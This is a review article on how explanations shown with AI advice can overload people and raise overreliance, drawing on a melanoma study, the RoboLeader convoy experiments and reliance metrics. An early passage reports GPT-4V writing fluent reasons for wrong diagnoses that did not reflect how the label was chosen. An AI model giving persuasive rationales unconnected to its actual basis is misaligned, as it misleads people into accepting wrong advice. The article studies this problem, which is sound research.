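# The costs of over-explaining: information overload and overreliance caused by AI explanations

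## Why systems explain themselves, and how explaining can cost

AI explanations are the reasons and evidence that software shows next to its advice so that people can judge it. Designers add them to systems for medical diagnosis, financial planning, military route planning and shopping. But explanations take time and attention to read, and in several experiments people who saw them accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the advice alone. Psychologists, doctors, economists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

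Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs of dark spots on skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. One version of the screen gave an AI system's diagnosis and a figure for its confidence. Another gave the same diagnosis with a short paragraph of reasons about the spot's symmetry, colour and border. In one case, the AI diagnosed melanoma when the spot was a benign mole with an irregular look, but its explanation still read smoothly: "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

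Xu and colleagues had trained an image classifier on photographs of moles and melanomas, and this classifier chose the label. They then gave the label to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, and asked it only to write reasons for that label. GPT-4V wrote reasons for wrong labels just as it did for right ones. So the paragraph listed features of the picture that would fit the label, but it could not describe how the classifier chose that label.

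### What counts as an explanation

From here on, an explanation means anything that a system shows with its advice to say why it gave that advice. Most people now see explanations as text, because chatbots produce it so easily. Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that counted most. In the skin study, this was a heat map over the photograph. An algorithm computed it from the classifier's internals, so it was more closely tied to the actual diagnosis than the paragraph was. A system can also show similar cases. The skin study used three training images with the same label as the diagnosis, two from patients with the same skin tone and one from a patient with the opposite tone. Another option is to point to sources, such as documents or passages that the person can open and read. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) also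 lists counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

A confidence figure is a borderline case of explanation. Xu and colleagues count it among their four explanation methods, but it shows how likely an answer is to be right without giving a reason for the answer. It also raises its own problems, so it is better treated separately.

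Explanations are supposed to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the skin study from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), says the aim is to help users know when to trust a model's predictions. For example, if the paragraph mentions an irregular border, a person who looks again at the photograph and finds a smooth one can overrule the diagnosis. For this to work, the person has to read the paragraph and be able to check it, and when the diagnosis is wrong, something in the paragraph has to look wrong too. Xu and colleagues found that their text explanations rarely contained made-up clinical signs and more often cited ambiguous features that were only partly present or hard to see. A careful reader could well have checked the sentence about the two halves against the irregular mole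 and agreed with it.

An explanation can be too long, too technical or too much on top of everything else on the screen for the person to process. It can also be understood and persuade the person to accept wrong advice. The skin study points to persuasion, since text reasons helped lay people most when the diagnosis was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, where he works, the study's lead author says training matters because an expert can test an explanation against what he or she already knows, while for a less experienced reader the explanation may become part of the evidence.

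Shortening an explanation is an obvious way to reduce overload, but it may not make the explanation any less persuasive. A short, fluent paragraph could easily persuade better than a long, awkward one.

### Reliance, trust and the two kinds of error

An AI-assisted decision is one a person makes after seeing an AI system's advice, which they are free to accept or reject. Reliance is the behaviour of following that advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers often measure by questionnaire. The two often go together, but a nurse may distrust a system and follow it anyway because there is no time to check, and a doctor may trust a system and still overrule it on a particular patient.

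More trust does not mean better decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reported on 116 clinicians who used a melanoma system that explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Compared with AI support that gave no reasons, the explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. They did not improve diagnostic accuracy, so a designer who measured only trust would have considered them a success.

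Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The two trade off in the lay experiment, where each participant judged 12 photographs that Xu and colleagues had chosen so that the AI diagnosis was right on ten and wrong on two. Someone who accepted every diagnosis would overrely twice, never underrely and get ten photographs right, while someone who rejected every diagnosis would never overrely, underrely ten times and get two right.

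Two people might each accept ten diagnoses and reject two. The first rejects exactly the two wrong ones and gets all 12 photographs right. The second rejects two of the right ones, which means making both kinds of error and getting only eight right. They rely on the advice equally often but differ in discrimination, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, whatever their general tendency to accept it.

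Trust calibration, by contrast, is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. In this experiment, a person who expects the AI to be right about five times in six has well-calibrated trust, but that expectation doesn't help them identify which two photographs to worry about. An explanation is worth including mainly if it improves discrimination, because a plain statement of the system's track record could calibrate trust more easily.

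### Automation bias, complacency and workload

Long before chatbots, researchers who studied pilots, plant operators and soldiers noticed that people defer too readily to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a recommendation because it comes from a system. Complacency is a failure to keep checking a system that usually works. An operator with several tasks attends to one and leaves another to automation that is not fully reliable.

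Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, list inexperience, high workload and consistently reliable systems among the conditions that encourage complacency. Reliability is an awkward condition for designers because improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Wright and colleagues also question how to interpret the behaviour. An operator who accepts a bad recommendation may have stopped paying attention, or may have realised that he or she did not know enough to overrule it. These operators look the same from the outside, but the first needs help staying alert and the second needs more information.

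Their own experiments used a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, an aerial drone and a ground robot. A software agent, RoboLeader, suggested route changes, which were right 66% of the time. Participants had to accept or reject each suggestion while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from their commander. This is much closer to how a busy person receives AI advice than judging a single photograph without distractions.

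Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person, and the convoy experiments measured it in several ways. The best-known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task on scales that include mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, frustration and how well they think they performed, and the ratings yield a global score. The questionnaire is cheap and easy to give, but it depends entirely on what people notice about themselves.

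Researchers therefore like to have a second measure. One option is a side task. If people spot fewer threats on the camera feeds when the route advice gets wordier, the advice is probably taking attention from the feeds. Another option is eye tracking, since pupils tend to widen as mental workload rises. In an earlier RoboLeader study, eye measures showed differences in workload that the subjective ratings had missed. But eye measures can also be ambiguous, since a long stare at one point can mean deep processing or daydreaming.

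### Three levels of transparency

People who build such systems often speak of transparency but disagree on what it is. Some researchers treat it as a property of the system, and others as the understanding the operator ends up with. Much over-explaining happens when a system meets the first definition but not the second, as when a display shows everything but the operator understands very little.

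The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, offers a way to sort what a display shows. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Wright and colleagues used it as their framework. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends what they mean, and then projects what will happen next. Each level of the SAT model supports one of these steps:

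- Level 1 covers what the system is doing: its goals and what is happening around it. For the convoy, this would be a message that the agent wants to change the route.
- Level 2 covers why. The agent might report dense fog on the planned road.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. The agent might add that the other road is probably clear, with a rough chance that it is not.

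A display's transparency level is how much of this it shows. Most AI explanations, including the paragraph about the mole, are at Level 2, and a confidence figure is at Level 3.

Wright and colleagues varied only the agent's reasoning, the Level 2 material. One group of operators got bare recommendations, a second also got the reason for each, and a third got the reason plus the time at which the agent had received its information. The researchers expected reasons to help, but too much detail to overload the operators and make them more complacent. Their first experiment roughly bore this out: reasons reduced complacent behaviour, and the added detail brought some of it back. The researchers attributed that return to ambiguity, so overload may be the wrong word for it. A time stamp adds very little information, but the operator has to work out whether a report of that age still counts.

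### Where the idea of information overload came from

In their 1967 work on human information processing, Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed that as people receive more information, the quality of their decisions rises, peaks and then falls in an inverted U-shaped curve. Information overload is the state past the peak, where further information makes decisions slower or worse.

Consumer researchers applied the idea to shopping. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (1974), Jacoby and two colleagues had 192 housewives choose among brands, varying both the number of brands and the amount of information about each. The results tended to confirm that shoppers can use only a limited amount of information effectively. In a 1982 experiment by Malhotra, respondents experienced overload when they had 10 or more alternatives to choose from, or information on 15 or more attributes.

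Management researchers arrived at a more general definition by thinking about organisations. Galbraith in 1974, and Tushman and Nadler in 1978, compared the information that a person must process to complete a task with the information that the person is able to process. Overload occurs when

information-processing requirements > information-processing capacity.

Overload can be measured by comparing the time a person needs with the time they have. A hypothetical doctor who needs 40 seconds to read and check the reasons for a diagnosis, but has 20 seconds for the patient's image, is overloaded even if the text is excellent. Because this measure doesn't depend on a fixed number of facts, it is easier to apply to AI advice than a count of brands.

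Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from marketing, accounting, organisation science and information systems, covering settings from supermarket shopping to auditing and physicians' decisions. Past the peak, they report, people stop integrating new information into the decision and find it harder to set priorities and recall earlier information. Later writers in their review added that the kind of information matters as well as the amount, since novel, ambiguous or complex material uses up capacity faster. The time stamp in the convoy experiment would fit this description.

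Some authors define overload by feelings of stress, confusion or anxiety, and study it with interviews and surveys. This definition can mislead when applied to AI explanations, because a person may feel comfortable while making worse decisions.

Eppler and Mengis call the curve controversial but finally confirmed, which seems somewhat generous. Their drawing of it is schematic, with no units on its axes, so a designer cannot use it to find the peak for a given task and person. Malhotra's thresholds hold for his shopping choices and probably not for much else. Time also seems to matter a great deal: people without a deadline can keep improving as information grows, and their performance drops only when they have to hurry. It is safer to conclude that overload is real but that its threshold varies with the task, the person and the time available.

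Quan and Chin apply the idea to AI, starting from Malhotra's finding that too many alternatives or attributes degrade judgement. Drawing on other researchers' work, they also report that evidence for the benefit of explanations in complex decisions is mixed and that persuasive explanations can increase overreliance. The inverted U does not account for this overreliance. In the brand experiments, the extra information described the options, and it did harm because there was too much to take in. The paragraph about the mole was only a few sentences long, nowhere near 15 attributes, but it argued for one answer.

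The same person can still have both problems. Someone with a queue of images and no time to check any of them has a strong reason to accept a plausible written explanation, and Wright and colleagues associate complacency with high workload, among other conditions.

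## How overreliance is measured

Researchers can measure overreliance only when they know the right answers and the AI gets some cases wrong, as in the melanoma experiment. Experiments differ mostly in what participants do before they see the advice, which limits the conclusions researchers can draw.

### Advice first or answer first

In an advice-first, or concurrent, design, the participant sees the case and the AI's advice together and gives a single answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this design because many real decisions do not start with an unaided answer, and because a person who has already answered may anchor on that answer.

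An advice-first experiment shows how often people agree with right advice and with wrong advice, but not why they agree. Suppose someone gets 60% of cases right alone on a task with two options, and never looks at the advice. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will match right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. A researcher would record this as accepting 40% of the wrong advice, although the advice had no influence.

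A comparison group without AI helps somewhat in measuring overreliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one of five groups solved visual puzzles without AI support. Comparing the groups shows how much the advice changed average accuracy, but not which participants it swayed on which puzzles.

In an answer-first design, the participant answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from other people, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used it to study people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The answer-first design has become the usual choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies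 and found that 20 used a design with two or more steps and four used an advice-first design, with some papers using both.

Answer-first experiments can show which answers changed after the advice and whether they improved. But answering first may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A participant who has answered alone has already done some thinking that a hurried doctor might skip, and may be reluctant to change their answer. Designers sometimes make people answer first to reduce overreliance.

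There is some evidence that people stick to their first answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets and estimated that people switched only 34% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image classification experiment that used both designs and found that people followed less advice when they answered first. So answer-first experiments probably understate how much wrong advice people accept when they see it from the start.

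Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its explanation by presenting them in separate steps. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had participants answer on their own, then showed them the AI's answer, then its explanation, and let them revise after each. The drawback is that this tests the explanation on people who have already considered the advice without it.

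The answer options also affect what a study measures. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, first planned to ask people whether a claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. They changed the options to using the AI's prediction or doing more research. This focuses the measure on the decision to rely on the AI, but it doesn't show what people who wanted more research would eventually have concluded.

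### Acceptance rates

The simplest measures are two acceptance rates:

acceptance of right advice = right advice accepted ÷ all right advice

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they don't accept.

In an invented example of how the two rates combine, people judge 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they accept 56 pieces of right advice and reject 12 pieces of wrong advice. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, so 56 + 12 = 68 final answers are right.

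With explanations, the same people accept 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. They accept 64 pieces of right advice and reject only eight wrong ones, so 72 final answers are right. Average accuracy rises by four percentage points, but overreliance also rises by half, from eight accepted errors to 12.

Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of their 22 studies. Some studies also report how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. In the example, agreement rises from 64 cases to 76. This increase is not very informative on its own, because it combines eight more cases of agreeing with right advice and four more of agreeing with wrong advice.

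On tasks with more than two options, someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted a recovery from wrong advice only when the participant picked the correct solution.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Acceptance rates still include the cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that leave these cases out. Both need an answer-first design:

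relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because if the person keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment. It is also hard to call it reliance when the person switches to a different answer after the AI has agreed with them.

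The results for the 100 cases look rather different under these measures. Suppose people's first answers are right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, and they never change an answer the AI agrees with. Their first answer is then wrong on 32 of the 80 cases with right advice, and right on 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice.

Without explanations, people got 48 of the cases with right advice correct on their own and 56 after seeing the advice. They switched to the right answer on eight of the 32 cases they had first got wrong, so RAIR is 25%. On the cases with wrong advice, they kept all 12 of their right answers, so RSR is 100%. They had already made all eight accepted errors on their own.

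With explanations, they switch to right advice on 16 of the 32, and RAIR doubles to 50%. They also give up four of the 12 right answers, so RSR falls to 67%. The advice and its explanation cause these four extra errors. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference between an AI causing a mistake and failing to prevent one matters ethically, and that seems right.

A single combined score would hide this kind of trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a real case, in which explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

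I would not read too much into small differences in these measures, though.

Each person contributes very few cases to each measure. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants each judged 16 hotel reviews, eight of them with wrong advice, and were right without advice a little over half the time. That left roughly four cases per person for each measure.

Researchers also disagree on what overreliance means. Schoeffer and colleagues define it over all the advice, so people overrely when the share they accept is larger than the share that is correct. By that definition nobody in the example overrelies, since people accept 64 and then 76 pieces of advice from an AI that is right 80 times. Overreliance does increase if each acceptance of wrong advice is counted.

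### The break-even accuracy

The explanations in the example raised average accuracy only because the AI was right so often. If the AI were right on only 60 cases and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would get 42 + 24 = 66 answers right without explanations and 48 + 16 = 64 with them.

Somewhere between 60 and 80, the explanations neither help nor hurt. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Explanations add 10 points to the acceptance of right advice, which matters on a share p of cases. They add 20 points to the acceptance of wrong advice, which matters on the remaining 1 − p. The effects cancel when

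p × 0.10 = (1 − p) × 0.20

which gives p = 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or two thirds. More generally,

break-even accuracy = loss on wrong advice ÷ (gain on right advice + loss on wrong advice)

where the gain and the loss are changes in the share of right final answers. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, the break-even accuracy is 50%. If it makes people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, it helps at any accuracy and there is no break-even point.

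The table applies the same acceptance rates to AIs of different accuracy.

| AI right on (of 100) | Right answers without explanations | Right answers with explanations | Change | Wrong advice accepted, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 60 | −5 | 20 and 30 |
| 60 | 66 | 64 | −2 | 16 and 24 |
| 80 | 68 | 72 | +4 | 8 and 12 |
| 90 | 69 | 76 | +7 | 4 and 6 |

Explanations look better when the AI is more accurate because people get more right advice to accept and less wrong advice to mislead them. But people are no better at catching errors, and in every row explanations raise the share of wrong advice they accept from 40% to 60%.

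This affects how to read experiments, because researchers often choose the AI's accuracy. Haduong and Smith's model was right 86% of the time on its test set, but they showed participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Schemmer and colleagues did the same with a model of the same accuracy. An even split gives researchers enough wrong advice to study, but average accuracy in such an experiment is a poor guide to accuracy in use. With the invented acceptance rates, explanations would lower average accuracy by five points in a balanced test and raise it by about six points with an AI that was right 86% of the time.

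The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed when the AI's accuracy changes, which may well be false. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people relied too much on highly capable AI and too little on weaker AI. If people become less careful as a system improves, they will accept a larger share of its wrong advice, so a designer should measure the rates again when accuracy changes.

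Average accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The loss in the equation then becomes 0.60, and the break-even accuracy rises to about 86%. The explanations would do more harm than good with the AI that is right on 80 cases, even though they raise average accuracy.

### Accepting more or discriminating better

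Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the same gain in accuracy can come from adopting right advice more often or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate these two effects.

Berger and colleagues apply it to advice-taking. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. In the standard version of the theory, each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less convincing, and the person accepts it if it is convincing enough. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, describes how convincing advice has to be before the person accepts it:

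d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Z is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.25 for 40%.

Without explanations, H is 70% and F is 40%, so d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78. With explanations, H is 80% and F is 60%, so d′ = 0.842 − 0.253 ≈ 0.59. The criterion drops from about −0.14 to −0.55, which means that people accept advice more readily. The lower d′ means that the explanations also made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. If only the criterion had changed, people who accepted 80% of the right advice would have accepted about 53% of the wrong advice, rather than 60%.

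Schoeffer and colleagues offer a check that needs no bell curves. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, and accept a share A of it, their expected accuracy on a two-option task is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

When the AI is right on 80 cases, accepting 64% of its advice at random would give 58.4 right answers, and accepting 76% would give 65.6. Accepting more advice therefore added about seven points by itself. But people beat the random figure by 9.6 points without explanations and by only 6.4 with them. They had become worse at telling right advice from wrong, which removed about three points and left a gain of four.

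*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and treats failing to tell cases apart as a separate source of loss.

A design can change how much evidence people need before saying yes (the criterion) without visibly affecting accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. A hit meant spotting a theme that was there, rather than accepting correct advice. People who got AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, but accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups.

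A d′ for advice also includes people's own skill at the task. The person who ignores the advice and is right 60% of the time would still have a d′ of about 0.51. And d′ cannot be calculated if someone accepts all or none of the wrong advice, since Z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. This will happen fairly often when each person sees only a handful of wrong cases, and researchers then have to adjust the rates or pool data across people.

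### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than measuring overreliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies included subjective measures such as trust, confidence or usefulness.

People's answers about trust are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI's advice more often if they scored higher on a scale of trust in it and willingness to believe it. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

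Trust scores can also fail to reflect a change in reliance. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR was about 30% without explanations and 39% with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

One problem with trust questionnaires is that they usually measure trust in the system as a whole, often once at the end, while overreliance happens on particular cases. Even if the scores predicted acceptance perfectly, they would not show whether the advice people accepted was right or wrong. Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. In the three-step experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made people more confident in their answers but not more accurate.

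## What extra detail costs in time, effort and errors noticed

A person has to read an explanation before it can help or mislead them, and reading takes time and working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind while they think about it. A convoy operator who reads that there is fog on the planned road has to remember this, recall whether anyone has since reported that the fog has lifted, and compare the two. Each further item in the explanation is one more thing to remember and possibly one more comparison to make.

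Reading an explanation uses the same memory as the main task. The operator is already keeping track of the route, the other vehicles and the last few messages, and a long explanation can make them forget the message that would have shown the advice was wrong. Other duties can suffer too, since someone who is reading is not looking at a camera feed. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people do worse at a main task when a second one interrupts it.

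But an explanation can also reduce verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check whether advice is right. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to work out from the map why the agent wants to change the route, and three seconds to read the reason in a message. The message saves five seconds for an operator who was going to check, but takes three seconds from one who was going to accept the change without checking, with no benefit unless the reason prompts a check. So extra text can raise or lower total effort, depending on what people would have done without it.

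### What the convoy operators had to do

Wright and colleagues recruited the 60 participants in the first of the two convoy experiments through a university system open to students and local residents. Their average age was 21. After about an hour and a half of training, each participant led a convoy through three simulated half-hour missions. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as fog, heavy traffic or a roadside bomb. When the convoy came near one, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

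Participants could catch every wrong suggestion by reading their commander's messages, which told them whether a hazard was still there or had cleared. If it had cleared, they should have kept to the original road. This was the case twice in each of the three missions, so six of the 18 suggestions each person saw were wrong. The commander's messages were easy to miss among requests for information and messages meant for other units, with something arriving about every 30 seconds. Participants also had to watch the cameras and click on hostile figures among civilians and friendly soldiers. Three of the 76 people who signed up fell asleep.

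The researchers put 20 people in each of three groups: one without reasons, one with reasons, and one with reasons and a time stamp. A reason named the hazard, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the time stamp showed how many hours earlier the agent had received the report.

Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and the simulation then paused until they had decided. Reading an explanation therefore took little time away from watching the cameras. The design could test whether extra detail muddled people's judgement, but it was poorly suited to measuring how slow reading affects other work that doesn't pause.

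### Fewer errors with reasons, more with time stamps

On average, people who saw no reasons accepted 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, compared with 1.14 for people who saw reasons and 2.65 for people who saw both reasons and time stamps. The group that saw only reasons differed significantly from both other groups. The table shows this result, the other main measures, and Experiment 2, in which 60 new participants had more information on their maps.

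| Average per person | Exp. 1: no reasons | Exp. 1: reasons | Exp. 1: reasons and time stamps | Exp. 2: no reasons | Exp. 2: reasons | Exp. 2: reasons and time stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right advice rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Right decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
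| Decision time, all suggestions (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Threats spotted on camera | 44 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 40 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. In Experiment 1, only two of the 20 people without reasons caught every wrong suggestion, compared with nine who saw reasons and six who also saw time stamps. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

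Short reasons seem to have made people better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more likely to reject advice. The group given reasons accepted 19% of the wrong advice, compared with 54% in the group without reasons, and rejected 9% of the right advice, compared with 7%. These averages give a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.4 without reasons, 2.2 with reasons, and 1.7 with both reasons and time stamps, which suggests that the time stamps undid more than half of the gain. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages rather than each person's own rates.

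A short reason probably helped because it named the thing to check. An operator who reads that the agent's reason is fog can look for the commander's message about fog. Without the reason, the operator has to recall which hazard lies ahead and then find the matching message. If so, the benefit depends heavily on the task, because the commander's messages were a reliable, independent source that settled the question, and many people who receive AI advice have no such source.

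The differences were smaller in scores for the whole task. Right decisions rose from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18 with reasons, which fell just short of statistical significance, and the drop to 14.7 with time stamps was well within chance. Two thirds of the suggestions were right and nearly everyone accepted those, so total accuracy understated the large differences on the six wrong ones.

### Time, trust and effort in the first experiment

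Longer messages did not measurably slow people down, although Wright and colleagues had expected them to. When the suggestions were wrong, decisions took an average of 7.6 seconds without reasons, 7.2 with reasons and 7.9 with time stamps, and none of these differences was significant. The messages in this experiment were short, and the researchers had expected the reading itself to add very little time.

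The researchers had also planned to treat quick decisions as a sign of complacency, but this was hard to do. When people in the reasons group accepted wrong advice, they took about six seconds, compared with eight or nine in the other groups. By that measure, the group that made the fewest errors was the most complacent when it made them. A simpler reading is that the six-second figure is unreliable, because only 11 people in the reasons group accepted any wrong advice, and they did so only a few times.

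The reasons group did better but trusted the agent least, scoring 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. People who saw time stamps trusted it most (61.6). The reasons group also rated the system least usable. Wright and colleagues conclude that these people did better because they were more critical of the recommendations.

Workload ratings differed little between the groups, at 64.7 without reasons, 65.2 with reasons and 60.7 with time stamps. Pupil size, the number and length of people's gazes at one point, and the number of threats they spotted did not differ significantly either. However, the group with reasons raised fewer false alarms on the cameras than the group without them (16 against 21).

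People who saw time stamps also reported less frustration and less time pressure than the reasons group, but these differences were not statistically significant under the stricter test the researchers set for comparing many ratings at once. The time-stamp group scored higher on questions about the convoy's surroundings. Wright and colleagues suspect that this was because the group attended to the surroundings at the expense of the route decisions.

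The workload findings are mixed. Wright and colleagues write in their discussion that ratings of effort rose as people saw more of the agent's reasoning, but the averages they list are 76, 71 and 72. In a separate analysis of the limited-information task, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that overall workload ratings fell slightly with more reasoning, but psychophysical measures did not match the ratings. They conclude that ambiguous information in the most detailed display increased effort. People apparently did not feel more burdened by the time stamps, but it is uncertain whether they were.

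### Why the second experiment gave a weaker pattern

In Experiment 1, the map showed hazards only on the original road. The researchers had told participants that the detour was at least as safe, and participants knew nothing else about it. An unsure operator therefore had a good reason to accept the detour, since taking it needlessly carried no visible risk.

Experiment 2 put hazards on the detour as well and gave people much longer explanations. A message might list a possible roadside bomb, a possible sniper and dense fog, and rate each as having a large, moderate or small influence on the agent's recommendation. The time-stamp version added the age of each report. If the amount of information alone causes problems, they should have been clearer in this experiment than in the first.

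People accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestion out of six without reasons, 0.90 with reasons and 1.50 with time stamps. The group with reasons again accepted the fewest, but the differences between the groups were not significant. This is partly because people who accept only one wrong suggestion in six have little room to improve.

With the map, even people who saw no explanations accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected far more right advice. Wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to about 1, while people rejected 3.75 out of 12 correct suggestions, compared with 0.85. Hazards on the detour gave them reasons to reject the advice whether or not it was right. Wright and colleagues at one point call the drop in wrong acceptances strong evidence that knowing the task environment reduces complacency, but they later acknowledge this problem and warn that the low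 number means little by itself.

People's ability to tell good advice from bad supports the more cautious view. The same rough calculation gives a d′ without reasons of about 1.5 in Experiment 2, compared with 1.4 in Experiment 1. The extra hazards on the map made people much less willing to accept advice, but hardly any better at telling which advice was wrong. In Experiment 2, d′ was still about 1.5 with reasons, and about 1.3 with time stamps. Reasons had improved people's judgement in Experiment 1, but did not visibly improve it in Experiment 2, where there were more hazards and the explanations were correspondingly longer.

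The longer messages slowed people down. People took about 12.5 seconds per decision with reasons and 10.9 without, a difference that was only marginally significant over all decisions but clearer when they accepted correct advice. Every group took three to five seconds longer than in the first experiment. People did not get more decisions right, and those given reasons got significantly fewer right (13.3 of 18) than the corresponding group in the first experiment.

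Even so, participants did not report more workload. Their ratings fell from 67.0 without reasons to 61.5 with the most detail, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their pupils were also smaller when they had reasons, which suggests less mental effort. A weighted list of hazards may have saved them some of the work of interpreting the map. The only hint of overload on the side task was that the time-stamp group spotted 40 threats, compared with 48 for the reasons group, a borderline result.

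Working memory also seemed to matter. Before the missions, participants judged whether sentences made sense while memorising a string of letters. In Experiment 2, people who scored lower on this test accepted more wrong advice, but the scores explained only about 8% of the variation between people. In Experiment 1, working memory had no significant effect on catching wrong advice.

### Too much information, or information nobody could use

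The time stamp in Experiment 1 was only a few characters long, so its ambiguity is a more likely cause than its length. Wright and colleagues told participants what the number meant but not how to use it, and they list this as a limitation of both experiments. Some people may have discounted old reports, and others may have ignored the age. People seem to have deferred to the agent when they could not interpret the number.

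Experiment 2 allows a rough comparison of volume and ambiguity. A weighted list of hazards added much more text than time stamps did, but people accepted no more wrong advice with the list than with no reasons at all. Adding time stamps to the list increased wrong acceptances, though not significantly. This suggests that ambiguity caused the errors and volume caused the delay.

Neither experiment separates the effect of ambiguity from the effect of volume, however. Doing so would require giving some people short messages and others long ones, and teaching half of each group a clear rule for using everything in the message, for example that any report more than three hours old needs confirmation. If people who learned the rule did as well as people who saw no time stamps, ambiguity would be the cause of the harm. If long messages still did harm after people had learned the rule, the cause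 would be volume.

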